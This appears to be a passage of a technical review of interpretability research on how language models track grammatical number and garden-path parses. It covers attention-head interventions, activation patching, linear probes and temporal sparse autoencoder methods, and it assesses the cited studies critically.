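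An attention head can follow grammar closely without controlling the model's predictions. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested four heads in the small version of GPT-2 that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In prompts like "The flower by the bed is", they forced these heads to attend only to "bed", then compared "blooming" with "made" as the next word. On their scale, 1 means the model treats "flower" as the subject and 0 means it treats "bed" as the subject. The average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. Random sets of four other heads had a larger effect than the four subject heads in 12% of resampled comparisons, or in 3.5% when the measure covered all possible next words. The evidence that these heads have a special role is mixed, and the model probably gets information about the subject from other sources too. This doesn't contradict the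 circuit in pythia-1b, because Timkey and Linzen used a different model and intervened at the verb, when the model had already received the verb's number, then measured the word after it.

### Singular as the default

A model may need no evidence from the subject to choose a singular verb. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, split an LSTM's verb scores into the parts that came from the subject and from the network's fixed offsets. With only the offsets, the network chose the singular verb in at least 93% of prompts with a prepositional phrase, even when the subject was plural. With only the part from the subject, it chose the correct verb for every plural subject but for only 90% to 93% of singular ones. Frequency doesn't explain this default, because the plural verbs in the test were over five times as common in the training text as the singular ones.

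The Pythia results look similar at the subject noun. The models preferred singular verbs before they had learned agreement, and all ten subject neurons in the final circuit are plural detectors. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) found the same asymmetry with sparse autoencoders. In Pythia-70m, removing plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject had the reverse effect. Singular features worked less well, and two larger models gave similar results.

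The default doesn't hold at every position. Two neurons in Yao and colleagues' circuit promote singular verbs, and at the last noun they are active with singular subjects and nearly inactive with plural ones. So an experimenter who changes "keys" to "key" should expect a plural feature to switch off at the noun, while a singular one may switch on only later. Inactivity at the noun is also ambiguous, because a plural detector is inactive both on "key" and on words that aren't nouns.

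Some number features are also narrower than their labels. Solinsky and Pakhomov found one that seemed to respond specifically to plural nouns for people, such as "children". Another affected the choice of a plural verb only when other words came between the subject and the verb. To detect such limits, the subject edits need to include nouns for both people and things, and some prompts need to end immediately after the subject.

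## Model states from before and after the disambiguating verb: two recent studies

In a garden-path sentence, unlike in an agreement prompt, the token that settles the parse comes late. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the model's states at "the deer" are already fixed when it processes "ran". Later words can still draw on those states, and Ding tested whether they do in 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters.

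The method comes from an experiment on people. Participants read a garden-path sentence and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". They gave the verb an object 33.6% of the time, compared with 29.1% after a version of the sentence with a clarifying comma. So the object reading they had just given up still affected what they said next. Psycholinguists call this *priming*, with the earlier sentence as the prime and the later one as the target.

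### The primes and the measure

| Prime | Example | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Garden path | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | an object reading that "ran" rules out |
| Comma | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods | the same verb with no object reading |
| Real object | While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods | an object reading that turns out to be right |
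| Intransitive verb | While the man slept(,) the deer ran into the woods | a verb that can't take an object, with and without the comma |
| "They" | While the man hunted they ran into the woods | a missing comma, but a pronoun that can't be an object |
| Passive | While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods | the words "hunted the deer" with no object |

The target has the same structure but shares no content word with the prime. The measure compares two strings that differ only in where the comma goes:

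$$L = \log P(\textit{While the nurse washed the baby,}) - \log P(\textit{While the nurse washed, the baby}).$$

In the first string, "the baby" is the object of "washed", and in the second it begins a new clause. A prime that raises $L$ makes the object reading more likely in the target. Ding uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Comparing the garden path with the comma prime wouldn't isolate the object reading, because a model that has just read a sentence without a comma may leave out the next one too. Comparing it with the "slept" prime changes the verb. Ding therefore subtracts twice:

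$$A = (L_{\text{hunted}} - L_{\text{slept}}) - (L_{\text{hunted + comma}} - L_{\text{slept + comma}}).$$

Suppose the four values are 1.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 (invented numbers). Changing "slept" to "hunted" raises $L$ by 1.0 without commas, and still raises it by 0.3 with commas, which rule out the object reading. The remaining 0.7, which Ding calls the *residue*, appears only when the comma is missing and the verb can take an object, which is when the object reading arises.

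### How much of the object reading remains

Averaged over 22 models, the residue was 0.72 nats, enough to double the odds of the object reading in the target. It was positive in every model, and its confidence interval was entirely above zero in 21. The same calculation with the real-object prime, in which "the deer" really is an object, gave about 0.95 nats, so the garden-path prime had 76% as large an effect.

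The missing 24% must come from the words after "deer", because both primes have the same states up to that point. So the rest of the sentence weakened the object reading's influence, but not by much.

The size of the residue varies with the sentences. The main set has 93 items, from Amouyal and colleagues and the SAP benchmark. The median residue was 0.36 nats on 48 held-out items from other sources and 1.05 nats on 42 items from an older study of human readers.

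The double subtraction does not rule out a comma habit. A model might infer from the prime that this writer omits commas after verbs that can take objects, and expect the same after "washed" without any object reading. The "they" prime has the same verb and the same missing comma. When Ding replaced the comma primes with this prime and its intransitive counterpart, 0.47 nats remained, so about two thirds of the effect requires a noun phrase that could be an object. Ding attributes the other third to the model expecting an object after "hunted", but a comma habit would produce the same result.

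The passive prime tests whether the string "hunted the deer" is enough by itself to produce the effect. Its median effect was 12% of the garden path's, but the figure was 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and more than half in two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. In those models, some of the residue may come from the neighbouring words rather than from a parse of the whole clause.

### Replacing the states of "the deer"

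Ding used activation patching on nine models to find where the target gets the object reading. At every layer, the patch replaces the states of "the deer" in the garden-path prime with those from the comma prime, where "the deer" is already a subject. The model then recomputes the rest of the prime. When the model processes the target, it can use the altered states at some positions and the original states at others, so Ding could change "the deer" alone or "ran into the woods" alone. The table gives the share of the residue that remained.

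| Model | "the deer" replaced | "ran into the woods" replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.28 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.01 | 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.01 | 1.89 |
| All nine models, pooled | 0.37 | 1.01 |

In all nine models, the noun phrase carried more of the residue than the main clause. In the two largest, replacing the noun phrase's states removed almost all of it, though the confidence intervals are consistent with about a fifth remaining. The target therefore gets the abandoned reading mainly from states the model computed before it processed "ran".

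Two more patches help rule out a side effect of the method. In seven models, Ding took the replacement states from "While the man slept the deer", which has no comma, and only 4% to 47% of the residue remained. The patch therefore does more than import information about a comma. Ding also took states from the object reading in a different context, adding "It was a quiet morning" before the prime. This left 70% to 111% of the residue, so overwriting the states does little unless the new ones contain a different parse.

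The effect of replacing the noun phrase's states also depends on the layer where replacement starts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, starting a quarter of the way up the network left 51% of the residue, but starting halfway up left all of it. The pattern was the same in Mistral-7B. Removing a feature at "deer" in the upper half of such a model should therefore have little effect on later sentences, whatever the feature represents.

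### A separate response to "ran"

The states after the noun phrase have a different effect, which shows up in a second measure. Ding measured the surprisal, $S$, of the main-clause verb "cried" after a target fragment with no comma, "While the nurse washed the baby". $S$ is high if the model expected "the baby" to be an object. The residue should raise $S$, but a model that has just seen one garden path might be less surprised by another, which would lower $S$.

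On average the two tendencies nearly cancelled, leaving a net effect of 0.05 nats. To separate them, Ding compared primes by how strongly the model expected an object after the first verb, and by how much more surprising "ran" was without the comma than with it. A stronger expectation of an object raised the effect on $S$ in all 22 models, while a larger increase in surprise at "ran" lowered it in 21. Ding calls the second pattern an *adaptation* towards the correct structure.

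Such comparisons between sentences can pick up other differences, so Ding also kept "While the man hunted the deer" fixed and varied only the continuation, which makes the states at "the deer" identical. More surprising disambiguating words still lowered the effect on $S$ in three models. They made no difference in the other two, where the earlier analysis had also found no such relation. This is good evidence that the three models respond to the disambiguating word, although five models are a small sample.

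Patching gave a matching result. Replacing the noun phrase's states lowered $S$ by 0.26 to 1.11 nats, and replacing the main clause's states raised it by 0.22 to 2.00 nats, so the two groups of states affect the next sentence in opposite directions.

Ding also replaced both groups of states at once, which left 32% to 67% of the residue on $L$. Ding reports that this is more than remained after replacing the noun phrase alone, and argues that the double replacement also removes the adaptation. That would make sense if the adaptation had been reducing the residue. But in most models a more surprising "ran" went with a larger residue on $L$, so the explanation fits $S$ better than $L$.

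The adaptation also appears when models write freely. After a garden-path prime, up to 29% of their completions were also garden-path sentences without a comma. These sentences have no object after the first verb, so they lower the count of objects. This made the simple comparison from the human experiment reliably negative in seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models tested. With the double subtraction, objects were 5 percentage points more common on average across 12 models.

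### Is the object reading a single direction?

A sparse autoencoder feature corresponds to one direction in the model's states, so it matters whether one direction carries the residue. Ding trained a linear probe on sentences without commas to distinguish "the deer" after "hunted" from "the deer" after "slept". The probe was also 96% to 99% accurate on sentences with commas, including "While the man hunted, the deer". A probe that only detected the verb could make the original distinction, but it would wrongly label "the deer" as an object in that sentence.

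The half of that test with real objects is less informative. Ding describes those noun phrases as following a comma, but "the deer" can't be the object of "hunted" if a comma separates them. The comma presumably comes after "deer", where it can't affect the noun phrase's states. If so, the probe had already trained on the same kind of states.

Removing the direction was much less successful than detecting it. In seven models, Ding defined the direction as the difference between the average states of objects and subjects, then moved the states of "the deer" along it to the subject value in the middle half of the layers. Between 50% and 92% of the residue remained. Equally large changes in random directions left 42% to 83%, and the object-subject direction did better than the random ones in only three models. Ding also found a direction by contrasting objects with subjects after a comma. This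 one did better than random in all seven models, but it also encodes whether there is a comma.

Information about which of the two parses applies appears to occupy several directions in these model states. So if removing one feature leaves the residue unchanged, the model may still be using the object reading. A modest drop in the residue is also weak evidence for the feature's label, since random changes of the same size as the removal can eliminate more than half of the residue.

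### The predictions that failed

Ding recorded predictions before each confirmatory experiment and lists how they turned out. Several failed:

- **Held-out sentences:** a stronger expectation of an object predicted a larger effect on $S$ in only 6 of 15 models. The relation with the surprise at the disambiguating word held in 9.
- **Other garden paths:** neither relation appeared for NP/S sentences. For MV/RR, the surprise mattered in six of nine models, but the expectation of an object mattered in none.
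- **Context sentences:** Ding added sentences such as "The man had been tracking the deer since dawn" to strengthen the object reading. They were supposed to raise the model's expectation of an object in over 70% of items, but managed only 48% to 64%, so the planned test was uninformative.
- **Free completions:** the simple comparison from the human experiment was positive in 4 of 12 models.

The double subtraction is also not fully independent of the data, because Ding defined it after looking at results from the first two models. The existence of the residue is still well supported, since it appeared in every model on the held-out items. The account of what makes the two effects larger or smaller is much less secure, because the failures mostly concern that part. For NP/S primes, the residue was tiny, at 0.03 nats, and was positive in 19 of 22 models.

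### What an early feature's later effect can show

Suppose an object feature fires at "deer", and removing it there makes an object less likely in the next sentence, after the model has processed "ran into the woods". Ding's results show why the model may still have responded to "ran". It can do so in its later states and still draw on the old states at "deer", which were computed without access to that word.

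The crossed test checks the two claims separately. It measures the feature's response at "ran" or later, and it tests the influence of the feature's earlier activation. The activation at "deer" can have a large influence however the feature responds at "ran".

This also limits one check in the crossed test, which is whether a feature stops influencing the answers once the decisive token contradicts it. The check is fair for the feature's activation at "ran" and afterwards, but the activation at "deer" may keep influencing the output even when the model has parsed the sentence correctly.

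The choice of output also matters. Ding asked the models "Did the man hunt the deer?" and they answered "yes" much more often after the garden path than after the comma version. But the items with the most wrong answers weren't the ones with the largest residue, and the correlation ranged from −0.30 to 0.15 in the ten models that could answer the control questions. Both measures were reliable, so noise doesn't explain this. A feature may therefore affect later sentences but not the answers, or the reverse.

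Persisting information does not always sit in the earliest states, either. Ding gave nine models statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of them, "Thursday" still influenced a later prediction by 0.6 to 2.3 nats more than in a control where Thursday was the day of a different event. In six of the nine models, the old value reached the answer through positions after the original statement, including the correction. One has to patch the states to find out which route a model uses.

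### Splitting a state into predictable and new parts

The state at "ran" can contain both information carried over from earlier words and a response to "ran", so a tool that separated the two would be useful. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) propose Temporal Feature Analysis, a method that looks suited to this. They object that standard sparse autoencoders treat the states at different tokens as independent. In real text, the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in a state.

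Their method divides the code for each state $\mathbf{x}_t$ into a *predictable* part $\mathbf{z}_{p,t}$ and a *novel* part $\mathbf{z}_{n,t}$:

$$\mathbf{z}_{p,t} = f(\mathbf{x}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{x}_{t-1};\, \mathbf{x}_t), \qquad \mathbf{z}_{n,t} = \sigma\big(D^\top(\mathbf{x}_t - D\,\mathbf{z}_{p,t})\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t = D(\mathbf{z}_{p,t} + \mathbf{z}_{n,t}).$$

An attention layer, $f$, compares the current state with the earlier ones and builds the predictable code from a weighted average of the earlier states. The method subtracts this code's reconstruction from the current state, and an ordinary sparse encoder, $\sigma$, encodes the remainder as the novel code. Both codes use the same dictionary of directions, $D$, but only the novel code has to be sparse.

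The names are easy to confuse. In the conference version, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) call their method a Temporal SAE. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a different training method, which encourages some features to stay similar across neighbouring tokens. This method is based on the assumption that meaning changes slowly over a text while syntax is local. Lubana and colleagues, however, report finding the parse of a garden-path sentence in the slow, predictable part.

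### The garden-path experiment

The experiment used 50 garden-path sentences and 50 unambiguous controls, all written by GPT-5. One pair is "The old man the boat" and "The sailors man the boat". Lubana and colleagues divided each sentence into a subject phrase, a verb and an object phrase, and averaged the codes of the tokens in each. They used cosine similarity to compare the verb's code with those of the subject and object phrases. The main results are for Gemma-2-2B, with three kinds of standard autoencoder for comparison.

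They expected the verb and subject to be about equally similar in the garden-path and control versions of a sentence, and the verb to be more similar to the object than to the subject. The similarities from the predictable code hardly differed between the two versions, while those from the standard autoencoders and the novel code differed a great deal. They also grouped the tokens of a few sentences by similarity. The predictable code put "man" with "the boat", while the standard autoencoders gave groupings that fit the misleading parse. They conclude that their method parses garden-path sentences correctly.

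The causal mask makes that conclusion hard to accept. Consider a longer sentence with the same beginning:

- The old man the boat.
- The old man the boat carried was asleep.

In the second sentence, "man" is a noun and "the boat carried" is a relative clause. The model's states are the same in both sentences through "boat", and the method computes each token's code only from the states up to that token. The similarities among "old", "man" and "the boat" are therefore also the same, so they can't show the correct parse of both sentences.

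Under the strict definition, the decisive token in "The old man the boat" is the full stop, which isn't in any of the three phrases. Excluding relative clauses without "that" makes the second "the" decisive, but the comparison between subject and verb uses only earlier tokens, so it still can't reflect a response to the decisive token.

A simpler explanation for the predictable code's stability is that the code is a mixture of earlier states and so changes slowly. Neighbouring phrases should then have similar codes whatever their syntax. A code with no information about the parse could also give the same similarities for garden paths and controls. The standard autoencoders, which Lubana and colleagues found to group tokens largely by word, should give different similarities just because "sailors" has replaced "old".

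The materials add some doubt because some controls change a word and others add a comma, so the averages combine different edits. One of the published garden-path examples, "The old train the young fight", is hardly a sentence without its comma. The experiment is weak evidence about syntax because it has only 50 pairs and no test that changes the codes and measures the model's predictions on these sentences. Lubana and colleagues call for more causal tests and note that a single attention layer may limit which dependencies the method can find.

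### Could the split isolate a response to the decisive token?

In its present form it can't, because the attention layer uses the current state to choose which earlier states to draw on, so the "predictable" part is not predicted in advance. Suppose there are only two earlier codes, $\mathbf{u}$ from "hunted" and $\mathbf{v}$ from "deer". If the next word is "ran", the weights might give $0.1\mathbf{u} + 0.9\mathbf{v}$, and if it is "it", they might give $0.7\mathbf{u} + 0.3\mathbf{v}$ (these numbers are also invented). The predictable part differs between the two continuations even though the context is identical, so it contains some of the response to the decisive token.

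The novel part has the opposite problem of containing too much. It includes whatever the context doesn't account for, and much of that is just which word appeared. Surprisal has the same problem.

A modified version could choose the weights from the state at "deer" instead of the state at "ran". The predictable part would then be a true forecast, identical for both continuations. Any difference between the continuations would appear in the remainder, and the crossed test could be used to check whether that difference depends on the reading or just the word. The forecast would probably fit less well, because predicting a state is harder than reconstructing it.

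Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, offer another way to separate old from new. Each of their features has a running state $h_j$ that combines its previous value with the activation $a_j$ at the current token:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}.$$

Each feature has its own $\lambda_j$, learned in training, and a value near 1 makes the feature change slowly. The carried-over term, $\lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)}$, can't depend on the current token, so two continuations can differ only in the other term.

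An object feature with $\lambda_j = 0.8$ and a running state of 1.0 at "deer" would still be at 0.8 after "ran", even if its new activation there were zero. Someone who looked only at the running state would think the feature had not responded to "ran". The new activation $a_j$ is the better measurement, but it comes from a state that also contains context, so the crossed sentences are still necessary.

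Luo and colleagues also compare their method with Temporal Feature Analysis. They say it adds about a billion parameters, while theirs adds 16,000, and that it reconstructs states less accurately at an equivalent budget. However, they are promoting a competing method, and Lubana and colleagues report that Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructs states about as well as standard autoencoders do. The more serious difficulty for testing a syntactic feature is that its predictable code is dense, with many entries active at every token, which makes it much harder to say which feature fires at "ran".
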